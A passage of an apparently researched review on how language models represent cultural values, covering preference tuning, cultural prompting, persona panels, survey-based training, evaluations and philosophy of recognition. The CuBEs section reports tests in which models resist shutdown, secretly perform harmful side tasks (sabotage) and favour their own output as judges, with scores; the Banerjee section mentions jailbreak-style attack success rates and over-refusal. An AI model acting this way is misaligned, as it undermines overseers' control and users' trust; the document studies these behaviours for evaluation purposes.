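Neither dataset was meant to teach values. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the dataset's answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, one company's decisions about contested questions can pass into another company's model through the training examples. Haslett and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why Chinese models answer like American ones.

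Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed much less. Their preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so they teach a model little about values. This fits the conversations that Yao and colleagues reanalysed, in which people cited helpfulness far more often than agreement with their values as the reason for their preferences.

The paper's conclusion that such tuning causes "minimal to no" change is still too strong. With one method, SimPO, support rose by 0.27 on climate change and 0.18 on immigration, both more than the 0.15 that the paper counts as a clear effect of instruction tuning on Alpaca.

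To test preference tuning on stronger training data, the researchers created two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Rewarding the supporting answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, while rewarding the opposing ones moved it only partway towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains against a separate reward model, hardly changed the model's stance in either direction because a penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

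The outcome in the 80% example is therefore possible but not automatic. It requires answers that differ in their values and a training method that follows the raters closely. Large companies' private datasets may meet these conditions more often than public ones do.

### Personal wishes and local customs

Alignment training does not push every model toward putting the individual first, a priority people often associate with American influence. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a person's wishes conflict with a local custom, and the models had to choose which to favor. For example, a visitor at a restaurant in the United States can tip the customary 15% to 20% or follow their own preference and round the bill to the nearest dollar.

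Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely. It made DeepSeek and especially Mistral more likely to follow the custom. The tuned Mistral almost always did so, even when both people would have been happy to ignore it. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for respect and appropriateness favours customs, while training for helpfulness favours what the user wants. That is plausible, but comparing models from different companies cannot test it, because their training differs in many other ways.

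After tuning, the models were also more willing to set a custom aside in Western and Latin American countries than in most of Asia or the Middle East. Customs may be stricter in some Asian and Middle Eastern countries. But when people in five countries judged the same kind of situation, they disagreed most about their own culture. A model that treats an Asian custom as settled may be stereotyping members of that culture as obedient when they disagree about the custom.

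### Telling a model whom to represent

The cheapest correction is cultural prompting. Luther and Brown told models that they were, for example, an average person from Japan answering a survey question. They then measured the distance from that country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. DeepSeek V3.1 gave mixed results:

| Country in the prompt | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
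|---|---|---|
| Japan | 251.9 | 98.0 |
| India | 167.8 | 81.1 |
| China | 257.7 | 180.4 |
| Iran | 154.4 | 125.9 |
| France | 153.1 | 208.7 |
| United States | 52.1 | 98.3 |

The prompt improved the match for four countries and worsened it for France and the United States. Telling GPT-5 to be Japanese barely reduced its distance from Japan, from 255.1 to 252.6, but increased its distance from the United States from 87 to 318 and left its answers closest to India's. The model evidently encoded some difference between Japanese people and Americans, but its answers still did not resemble Japan's.

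Hofstede's formulas magnify small differences, so the individual figures are unreliable. Cultural prompting did better on other measures. Daryani and colleagues found that naming a country cut the models' error on the Inglehart–Welzel map by more than half. The format of the task may matter, because Daryani and colleagues asked models to describe a population, while Luther and Brown asked them to play an average member of one. Asking for an average person can also produce a stereotype, since that person may hold a combination of views that few real people share.

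*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. It scored prompts by the distance between a model's answers and a country's position on a map of survey values. Ordinary prompts that named the country reduced this distance for all five open models, although a sizeable error remained. For Llama 4, every version of the automatic search reduced the distance more than these prompts did.

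The prompt search minimises the same distance that researchers use to judge the outcome, so a better score shows only that the prompt elicits better survey answers. Researchers would have to test advice or stories to find out whether anything else improved. The gain may not carry over, because models can already report a country's values fairly well and then ignore them in a different task.

Developers can also intervene inside the model. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* identified internal features that become active for particular cultures and strengthened them while the model was writing. In most setups, the resulting text was more faithful to the culture and had rarer cultural details than text from an explicit prompt. But the features did not cleanly separate neighbouring countries. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared some of them, and features related to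 China dominated the group. Strengthening a shared feature for Thailand could therefore make a text more Chinese. This would be the same problem African readers noticed in stories about their own communities, where neighbouring cultures were substituted for theirs.

### Panels of personas

A single persona cannot represent a country whose people disagree. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISCA, a method that uses four persona prompts per country and does not retrain the model. The researchers build the prompts from World Values Survey data: one each for younger, middle-aged and older people, and one for the whole country.

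The model then chooses between two options under each prompt. The researchers record how strongly it leans towards one option and average the four results. They also pull each new decision towards a running average of earlier decisions for the same country. A further step makes a small adjustment to the result and limits this adjustment when repeated calculations disagree, but removing the step slightly improved the scores on all seven models.

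The main test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, such as younger or older people, or more people or fewer. Millions of people had answered dilemmas like these in an earlier online experiment. For each of 20 countries, the researchers compared the model's preferences on six attributes with the human ones. If m is the model's figure for an attribute and h is the human one, the error is

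√Σ(m − h)².

Dao-Sy and colleagues did not give the method any of the human answers to the dilemmas. The error fell by 10% to 24% on six of the seven models and by 3% on the smallest:

| Model | Error before | Error with DISCA | Reduction | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 21.4% | −0.01 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 0.403 | 0.350 | 13.1% | 0.62 |
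| Phi-4 14B | 0.454 | 0.346 | 23.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 18.9% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 20.1% | 0.45 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.638 | 0.571 | 10.4% | −0.35 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.495 | 0.478 | 3.4% | 0.46 |

A prompt that only described the country's values barely changed Phi-4's error, which went from 0.454 to 0.452. Asking the model to answer as six different people lowered the error to 0.364, achieving most of the improvement that DISCA did.

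A model's error can fall without the model learning what people in a country prefer. Suppose people spare one side in 75% of cases on one attribute and 60% on another, while a model does so in 100% and 20%. The error is about 0.47. Deciding both by coin toss would reduce it to about 0.27, even though a coin toss uses no information about the country. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards less extreme decisions. For Llama 3.3 and Phi-3.5 mini, the order of the six preferences was still not positively related to the human order after the correction.

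The researchers also tested whether DISCA depends on representing the right country by giving it the wrong country's profile. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the error by at most 0.003, compared with a total improvement of 0.07 to 0.09, so most of the gain on that model had little to do with which country the panel represented. On the 14B version, the most distant country's profile raised the error by about 0.02. The total improvement there ranged from 0.008 to 0.073, depending on which run of the uncorrected model served as the baseline.

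The correction increased the error for some countries. Germany's error rose by about a third on both Magistral and Qwen2.5 7B, which had been unusually close to German answers before the correction. It rose even though Germany was one of the five countries the researchers had used to choose the method's settings. Vietnam's error rose on three models.

DISCA's gains partly carried over to other tests. It raised accuracy on a test of social etiquette by about two percentage points, but averaging the personas did nearly as well. It also brought answers closer to national opinion on GlobalOpinionQA. On two other tests of cultural values, a prompt that named the country or a plain average of the personas worked better than DISCA.

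In a writing test that did not name the country, using DISCA to choose passages raised the number of things typical of the target country from 8 to 47 across 288 prompts for Qwen2.5 7B. It is unclear whether people from a target country would welcome this, because clichés would also raise the count, and the Indian readers in the study by Bhagat and colleagues objected to clichés.

The panel also represents only some of the disagreement within a country. It has personas for three age groups but no separate ones for religious minorities, regions or social classes. In just over half of the scenarios on the two Qwen2.5 models, at least one persona was worse off by the method's own internal measure. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn against inferring anyone's values from their nationality and recommend using a person's own stated preferences where possible.

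### Training on survey answers

Retraining can change a model more deeply than a prompt can, but a model trained for a region does not necessarily learn that region's values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which regional models learned the local language but still reflected American values. The researchers created training data from people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart.

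Researchers sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do or value. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fit the person's values and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples. For each of five of the countries, the researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the fitting responses.

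A further test used a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions using a survey of more than 17,300 managers. Each model gave advice on 900 dilemmas, such as whether employees should get equal or merit-based bonuses, and GPT-5 Mini scored the advice on each dimension. The average error fell most for India (27.7%) and least for Japan (15.7%). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

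This is better evidence of carry-over than a test on similar survey questions would be, because the training and the test used different people, questions and theories. Using real survey answers also helped. For India, data made from real answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same amount of data made from invented personas.

However, the five trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between the five countries' GLOBE profiles. Much of the improvement may therefore be a shift that all five models shared, away from Llama's defaults and towards values common to the five countries. Scoring each model against the other four countries would show how much of its gain was specific to its own country.

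Most of the variation was lost in training. The generated examples still differed by country, since a simple program could identify a person's country from them 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% by guessing. Training the model directly on the preferred responses, instead of using DPO, kept 30% of the variation.

People from the countries also judged the result, a step that few tests of correction methods include. In blind comparisons, evaluators preferred the trained model's response to the original's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be due to chance. These figures probably overstate the difference a user would notice, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most.

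The evaluators had to choose the response more typical of values commonly held in their country. This avoids confusing one person's opinion with the nation's, but it can also reward stereotypes. One evaluator called a response "quintessentially Indian", which could mean that it was accurate or that it was a caricature. Agarwal and colleagues recognise the problem but don't propose a rule for when a model should express a country's typical values.

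The training data preserve disagreement within each country because every example comes from one person's answers. But someone who uses the Indian model without describing themselves still gets the answer that training made most likely. If 80 of the 100 Indians in the sample put family duty first, the model will tend to favor their view over that of the other 20, just as ordinary preference tuning tends to favor the majority of raters. A model trained for each country can therefore match the country's average more closely and still override the values of people who differ from it.

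## Tests in realistic conversations and records of actual use

A model trained on Indian survey answers may give more typically Indian advice on a written dilemma, but people seldom ask a chatbot about a clearly stated conflict of values. A parent in Manila might write that their baby has a fever, that a visitor admired the baby that morning, and that the grandmother thinks the fever and the visit are connected. The parent doesn't mention nationality or ask about anyone's values, but a good answer depends on recognising what the grandmother believes.

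Realistic tests imitate messages like this one. The situation's details suggest the user's culture, but nothing in the message reveals that the test concerns values. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on a model's stated values, which sometimes conflict with the actions it chooses. Longer tests can also detect changes after the first answer, as when GPT-5.6 Terra set Catholic teaching aside at the user's request.

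### Conversations set in twelve countries

In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested whether a cultural setting changes how models behave. They adapted Bloom, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing language models with other language models. One model writes scenarios designed to bring out a behaviour, another plays the user over several turns, and a third reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present).

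Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, after human judges preferred its work in 80% of comparisons with other models. The instructions ruled out scenarios that merely stated the user's nationality. Gemini 3 Flash played the user and also did the scoring. The conversations were all in English and concerned work, health or family in Australia, Canada, Egypt, France, Germany, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Uganda, the United Kingdom or the United States. For comparison, the researchers ran the process without specifying a culture.

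Two of the six behaviours concern how a model treats a group's values. Political bias includes dismissing the user's viewpoint, covering one side more fully, and refusing political questions without a good reason. Implicit stereotyping means attributing traits to people because of their group, through framing or story choices rather than open claims.

The other four are general safety concerns: resisting shutdown, reinforcing a user's delusions, secretly carrying out a harmful side task on instruction (sabotage), and favouring the model's own output when it is supposed to judge neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0 for sabotage in Canadian settings and 10.0 in Pakistani ones. That difference, if real, is a serious safety problem, but it doesn't involve misreading anyone's values.

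The researchers tested 13 models. For each behaviour, a model had nine conversations per country and nine with no culture specified. These are some of the average scores, with the countries combined:

| Model | Behaviour | No culture | 12 countries | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | 5.32 to 6.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | Political bias | 8.00 | 5.01 | 0.97 to 4.42 |
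| Claude Opus 4.5 | Political bias | 2.56 | 2.45 | −1.37 to 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | Stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 | −4.29 to −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Stereotyping | 6.11 | 5.91 | −1.94 to 2.18 |
| Kimi K2 | Sabotage | 4.67 | 8.31 | −6.22 to −0.98 |

Ayad and colleagues conclude that a test with no cultural setting is a poor guide to how a model will behave in one. This is clearly true of some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose political bias almost vanished when a cultural setting was added. But for 64 of the study's 78 pairs of a model and a behaviour, the interval for the difference includes zero. Many of these intervals are wide, so there may be real differences that nine conversations were too few to reveal.

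Differences between individual countries are even harder to establish. Kimi K2 varied most, with an average gap of 4.56 points between its highest and lowest conditions. The widths of the published intervals suggest that scores for single conversations often have a standard deviation of about 3 points. An average of nine scores would then have a standard error of about 1 point (3/√9), and the highest and lowest of 13 such averages would typically be about 3.3 points apart even if culture had no effect. Much of the variation may therefore come from the particular scenarios.

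A cultural setting clearly increased stereotyping in only three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two Claude models still averaged just 2.14. The cultural setting clearly reduced political bias in five models and didn't clearly increase it in any.

One possible reason is that the topics changed. When no culture was specified, the political scenarios centred on the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while many set outside the West were about religion or colonial history. A model might really be more even-handed about Egyptian politics than American politics. But the judge might be worse at detecting slant on Egyptian issues, and so give some slanted answers the same low scores as fair ones.

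### Where model judges and people disagreed

To check the judges, Ayad and colleagues recruited 60 people, five for each country, all of whom were from it or had an ethnic tie to it. Each read 31 short conversations or excerpts set in their own culture and decided whether the AI showed the behaviour, partly showed it, or didn't. The excerpts covered 11 questions on which reasonable people might differ, such as whether presenting both sides always makes an answer balanced.

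One excerpt concerned usog, a Filipino folk belief that a stranger's greeting or admiration can make a child ill. The AI rejected usog as an explanation and put medical causes first, but helped the user keep a log of the visit and the symptoms for a doctor. The raters had to decide whether this help validated the belief. On questions of this kind, every country's raters tended to be lenient. A stricter judge would mistake helping a user for endorsing the user's belief, and a model trained to satisfy that judge might refuse to help.

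Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than those in the other countries when a reply invoked a stereotype. The paper reports that the majority label was the same in every country on only one of the 11 questions. It is inconsistent about how many questions split the countries between yes and no. The number is four in the text, but according to a figure caption, eight questions drew all three labels, which would mean that at least eight had both yes and no answers.

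These disagreements are weaker evidence of cultural difference than they seem, because each country's raters read different excerpts. The German excerpt may have contained a milder stereotype than the Pakistani one. The groups are also small. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries think a reply is biased. With five raters per country, the two majorities would disagree about 43% of the time. Pooling around three excerpts per question, as the study's numbers allow, would lower this only to about a third, even if every rating were independent.

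Raters from the same country often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The weighting treats a disagreement between "yes" and "no" as more serious than one between "yes" and "partly". Kappa was 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.13 in India and only 0.10 in France, so the French majority label is an unreliable standard for evaluating any judge.

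Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority label for 67.7% of the excerpts, with a kappa of 0.63. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same kappa but cost too much to use for the whole experiment. All four judge models tested agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other. Ayad and colleagues found that the models' labels varied less between cultures than people's did, as if the models applied one typical viewpoint everywhere.

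Some of that extra human variation would come from having only five raters. But the result fits the study of African stories by Ochieng and colleagues, in which model judges gave Xichangana stories far higher scores than local readers did. In both studies, a good average match with people hid poor matches for particular groups. Developers could keep all five human labels for each excerpt instead of only the majority label, which would at least show when a model judge agreed with only one part of a divided community.

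### Tests that try to provoke cultural harm

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Somnath Banerjee's doctoral thesis, tests more directly for cultural harm, which it defines broadly enough to include harm without hostility. The test data cover 12 main cultures and the subjects most likely to cause harm in each. They include a global set and a local set, which language models helped expand from seed material.

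The thesis measures harm by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. The measure comes from research on getting models past their safety training, and it is best at catching hostility. If a prompt asks a model to explain why some group is backward, a harmful answer is easy to recognise. Answers that misread a group's values are easier to miss. If a Jain user asked for a high-protein diet and the model suggested eggs, the answer would override a religious commitment to non-violence without being hostile. A judge would count it as harmful only if the judge recognised that commitment. A low attack success rate is therefore better evidence that a model avoids demeaning a group than that its answers take account of the group's values.

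The tests include single questions and conversations of several turns. In a conversation, the user can object, add details or lead the model towards a harmful answer one step at a time, and the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. This resembles real use more closely, but it makes the rates of harmful answers in the two kinds of test hard to compare. A higher rate in longer conversations doesn't by itself show that pressure from the user makes harmful answers more likely, because each turn is another chance for one. If a model had an independent 5% chance of causing harm at each turn, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five turns would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

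Banerjee also built a preference dataset and used it to train Llama to favour culturally sensitive answers over harmful ones. The training used either DPO or odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines training on good answers with training on preferences. The thesis reports that both methods reduced Llama's attack success rate on the global single-turn questions.

A model could avoid demeaning answers by refusing to discuss religion or caste at all, but this would replace them with omissions. The thesis therefore tests for over-safety, the refusal of harmless requests. It also scores the trained models for empathy, cultural sensitivity and culturally aware helpfulness. Of these, helpfulness matters most to the Jain user, who needs an egg-free diet more than an apology for the earlier suggestion of eggs.

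### Values in Claude's real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can study what their models write to actual users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had Claude identify the values in its own responses. They defined a value as a normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. They found 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations. Many were practical or concerned with knowledge, and some, such as transparency, appeared across many contexts. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time.

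Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compared these values across the 20 languages that people use most on Claude.ai. The researchers merged the earlier list into 339 broader values and sampled 309,815 conversations in which the user had set a subjective task. The sample was split evenly between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language. Claude marked each value as present or absent. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together, and found four main axes:

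| Axis | Languages closest to each end |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic for deference, English for caution |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic for warmth, English and Russian for rigour |
| Depth or brevity | English for depth, Arabic for brevity |
| Candour or execution | Dutch for candour, Indonesian for execution |

Warmth in Hindi and Arabic meant polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. Rigour in English and Russian meant challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and form different impressions of how good it is.

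Languages differed most on the warmth and candour axes. The main text doesn't quantify those differences, but it does quantify the ones between the three models. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If conversations follow a bell curve with the overall spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Users might notice this difference over many conversations, but they couldn't reliably infer it from one.

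The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a report on the study, adds that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026 and that Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation remaining after the adjustments. A conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution, so a middle position on either of those axes may mean that both traits were present.

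These axes mostly describe Claude's manner. A warm answer in Arabic might respect the user's religious duties or ignore them. Most of the 339 values contribute little to any axis, so a model could neglect a value that matters greatly to one community while its scores on all four axes barely changed. Researchers could learn more from the underlying labels by taking conversations in which users expressed the same value, such as a duty to parents, and comparing how often Claude's answers supported it in each language.

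### Why Claude's answers might differ between languages

The differences may be appropriate adaptations to different conversational norms. Criticism that sounds useful in Russian might sound rude in Hindi. A Hindi answer that pointed out the same flaws in the business plan more gently would serve the user just as well, but one that left them out to be polite could cost the user money.

They may also be stereotypes, because the language someone writes in is a poor guide to what they want. Arabic speakers live in many countries and disagree about deference as much as anyone else. An Indian lawyer who writes to Claude in both English and Hindi has the same values in either language, but may get tougher criticism in English.

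The differences between languages may instead come from who the users are and what they ask for. An earlier Anthropic analysis found that the topics people bring to Claude vary considerably by language. The 2026 study adjusted for topic and task, but broad categories can still contain different mixtures of people. Suppose Claude is warm to 60% of students and 30% of professionals who want feedback on a plan, whatever language they use. If students make 70% of the Hindi requests and 30% of the Russian ones, and professionals make the rest, Claude will be warm in 51% of the Hindi conversations and 39% of the Russian ones. Language would appear to affect Claude's warmth even though Claude treated each group the same way in both languages.

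The labelling could also produce differences. Hindi has respectful pronouns and verb forms, and a model might label this ordinary grammar as warmth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the labels by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out some remaining bias. Translated conversations are an imperfect check because the translator also has to choose how polite to be.

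Anthropic suggests that uneven training data may partly explain the variation between languages. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and the texts in some languages may come disproportionately from professional writing. Anthropic does not yet know which explanation is right or how much variation is desirable.

Researchers could control for differences in users and their requests by writing the same request in several languages and keeping the details about the user constant. Bilingual people could compare the answers, and speakers of each language could then judge whether the remaining differences were good manners, condescension or lost information.

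### What usage records leave out

Records of real use don't usually identify the user's social group. A conversation in English about fasting might come from a Muslim in Leeds, a Catholic in Manila or someone on a diet. Researchers can use what users say about themselves, but users who mention their religion may differ from those who don't.

The records also rarely show what users thought of the answers. Someone who receives a culturally tone-deaf answer may complain, rephrase the question or just close the window. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early results from a University of Oxford group that had studied Claude conversations. Users tended to have positive feelings when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The results don't show which came first. Cheerful users may also elicit warmer answers, so this is another way users themselves could cause some of the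 differences between languages.

The Oxford group was one of three outside teams in a pilot programme for studying Anthropic's usage data. To protect privacy, the teams saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Claude assigned the categories by answering a question that the researchers had written. A badly worded question could produce misleading results, and nobody could check them against the original conversations. The teams practised on WildChat, whose conversations are public, but people use it more for casual and creative purposes than they use Claude, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's data.

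Respondents to Cohere's survey reported that AI had violated their cultural norms, but nobody could read the conversations. Combining such reports with records of conversations would require users to share a conversation, say which group's values were at stake, and explain what the answer got wrong. As a step in this direction, Anthropic proposes asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude or the quality of Claude's decisions, and comparing their answers with the values Claude expressed.

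Later effects are even harder to trace, because the conversation may end before the user acts on the model's response. A group at Stanford University, also part of the pilot, found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. A user might add a missing apology before sending an email to their boss, but the record would show only the draft without it.

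## When departing from a group's values wrongs the group

An act can wrong people without harming them, as when a stranger reads someone's diary and tells nobody. If misrepresenting a group's values is a wrong of this kind, critics can object to it without showing that a model's answer left anyone worse off, which records of use rarely reveal. The main philosophical accounts of misrepresentation are about people and institutions, so it is unclear whether they apply to a system that has no attitude towards the group.

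### Recognition and identity

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), argues that people work out who they are in dialogue with others, partly by accepting or resisting what others see in them. If a society keeps portraying a group in a demeaning way, the group's members may come to believe the portrayal, which Taylor counts as real damage. One of his examples is the complaint that a reading list of mostly white male authors gives women and nonwhite students a demeaning picture of themselves, even if only by omission.

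A reading list can do damage without having an attitude towards anyone, so on this account a chatbot could do similar damage. But the damage occurs only if readers accept the picture they are given. A French official who laughs at GPT-3's summary of secularism isn't harmed in this way. This part of Taylor's argument therefore depends on the changes in belief that Chien and Danks want researchers to measure. Taylor also describes misrecognition as a lack of due respect, and a lack of respect doesn't depend on its effects. A model can't respect or disrespect anyone, but its developer can, for example by selling the model in a country without asking anyone there to check its descriptions of them.

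Taylor thinks people can respect a culture without approving of it. He proposes a presumption that everyone can learn something important from any culture that has sustained a whole society for a long time, though he is unsure whether anyone can demand this presumption as a right. He argues that nobody can demand a favourable verdict, because a verdict means something only if the judge has studied the culture and could have reached a different one. Taylor calls praise on demand condescending, and a model trained to compliment every tradition would often give such praise. A developer who accepted the presumption would instead train the model to explain a tradition's own reasons before assessing them.

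Taylor also denies that liberal secularism is neutral ground where all cultures can meet. The separation of church and state grew out of Christian history, and mainstream Islam does not separate religion from politics in the same way. A model that defaults to secular liberal values when the user hasn't stated any is therefore not neutral. Taylor accepts that liberals sometimes have to take sides, as they did when the novelist Salman Rushdie's life was threatened.

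### Equal standing

In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), the philosopher Nancy Fraser objects to treating misrecognition as an injury to identity. In a revised version of the essay, published in *Recognition Struggles and Social Movements* (ed. Hobson, 2003), she sets out an alternative, the status model. On this model, institutions misrecognise people when the cultural values built into those institutions prevent people from taking part in social life as equals. Her examples include marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples and police practices that associate certain races with crime. The injustice lies in the rule and its effect on people's standing, regardless of how they feel about themselves.

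On this account, misrecognition requires an institution but not a hostile attitude, since a marriage law can cause it. Fraser says that free-floating representations do not cause misrecognition, so a bad summary on one person's screen would not qualify, but the same summary could if a government office used it. The UK Home Office, for instance, has piloted language models that summarise information about asylum seekers' countries of origin. If such a summary described a persecuted religious practice as a harmless custom, an applicant might have to argue against the official record to be believed.

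GPT-3's summary of French secularism would probably not count as wronging French people, since it did not stop them from participating as equals in anything. A popular chatbot is harder to classify. If schools, employers and public offices all rely on the same model, its usual outputs start to work like the informal social practices that Fraser counts as institutions.

The status model also changes the remedy, because some people need others to acknowledge a difference, while others need outsiders to stop exaggerating one. A Muslim patient may want medical advice that takes Ramadan into account, whereas an Indian engineer may want a chatbot to stop assuming that her parents will choose her husband. Training a language model on national values helps the patient more than the engineer. A weakness of Fraser's approach is that it barely addresses cases where someone reads a demeaning portrait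 in private and believes it, but their public standing stays the same.

### Credibility and concepts

In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) argues that a hearer who gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice wrongs that person as a source of knowledge. She calls this testimonial injustice. Her opening example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition" rather than fact. The father may mean well, and Fricker argues that stereotypes can influence people who don't consciously believe them, but the hearer in such cases is still prejudiced.

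A language model has no prejudice in this sense, although its training text may contain plenty. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) attribute part of the problem to the people who use models. Readers may give a model too much credibility because its output seems objective, and trust it over people with direct experience. For example, a pupil in Hawaiʻi might believe ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook over a grandparent's. *Equity Bias* (2026) states that AI systems themselves commit testimonial injustice, but on Fricker's definition it is more accurate to say that people commit it with a model's help.

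Fricker's other category, hermeneutical injustice, fits models more easily. It occurs when a society lacks the concepts that a disadvantaged group needs to make sense of its experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that the prejudice is structural, so no individual has to be at fault. Kay and colleagues apply the idea to models that lack the means to interpret a group's experience. They also cite the philosopher José Medina's distinction between groups that nobody notices and groups that people notice but misunderstand. This is close to the difference between failing to recognise a value and overriding it.

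In many of the cases studied, however, the group already has the concept. Persian speakers have a word for taarof, and the French have one for laïcité. Rebecca Mason argues in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that marginalised groups may understand themselves well while the dominant culture ignores their explanations. Goetze calls it hermeneutical dissent when such groups develop their own ways of interpreting their experience (*Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, 2018). Mason's description fits language models better than a lack of concepts does. The models that wrote stories about India, for example, often had the right information but didn't use it.

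Romdenh-Romluc points out in *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority* that treating a group's own interpretation as correct can't always be the right remedy. Groups often hold competing views of the world, and a disadvantaged group's view may be one that nobody should accept. A developer who wants to respect a group's values therefore also needs to decide whether those values can be mistaken.

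### Relativism, universalism and value pluralism

A moral relativist holds that what is right depends on the society, so one society's basic values can't be objectively better than another's. A universalist holds that some values, such as freedom from torture, apply everywhere. Relativism doesn't require a model to defer to local values, because "always defer to local values" is itself a rule for every society, and a relativist has no grounds for imposing it on a society that prizes spreading its own beliefs. Under relativism, it is also unclear which group's values apply when a user belongs to several, like a Catholic in Manila who works for a Dutch company.

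Value pluralism, which guided the GPT-3 tests, accepts several conflicting values without deriving them all from one. Johnson and colleagues place it between relativism and absolutism. They describe pluralism as agnostic about how values rank, but also say that some morals are more rational than others. They criticise relativism for providing an excuse for hate speech. These claims are compatible only if a pluralist can reject some values without ranking all the rest.

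The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a way to do this in his 1970s essay *The Fragmentation of Value*. He listed five kinds of value: obligations to particular people, general rights, the overall benefit to everyone, achievements such as art and science that matter for their own sake, and commitment to one's own projects. He argued that these come from different points of view and share no common scale. People can still decide particular cases sensibly, as an experienced judge does, without a formula for converting one value into another.

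Preference tuning uses a common scale, because a reward model gives every answer a single score. Suppose it gives the same score to advice to stay near ageing parents and advice to take a job abroad. If the job then paid slightly more, and the model scored higher pay as an improvement, the advice to leave would score higher. A person torn between the two might not think a small pay rise was enough to decide the choice. The scores may still predict what most raters choose, but a developer would be wrong to treat them as proof that one value outweighs the other. A pluralist would often prefer a model that explains the conflict and leaves the decision to the user.

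### Members who disagree

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the powerful members of a group, usually men, tend to define its beliefs and speak for it. Outsiders who defer to the group may therefore be deferring to its powerful members. Her leading example was the French government's decision in the 1980s to quietly let immigrant men bring several wives into the country. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, they found that the women considered polygamy barely tolerable in Africa and unbearable in France.

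Fraser similarly argues that a movement that demands respect for a group's authentic identity pressures members to conform, dismisses internal critics as inauthentic, and hides the struggle over who gets to speak for the group. Both arguments support including these critics in any description of the group, but they don't support a model that replaces the group's values with liberal ones.

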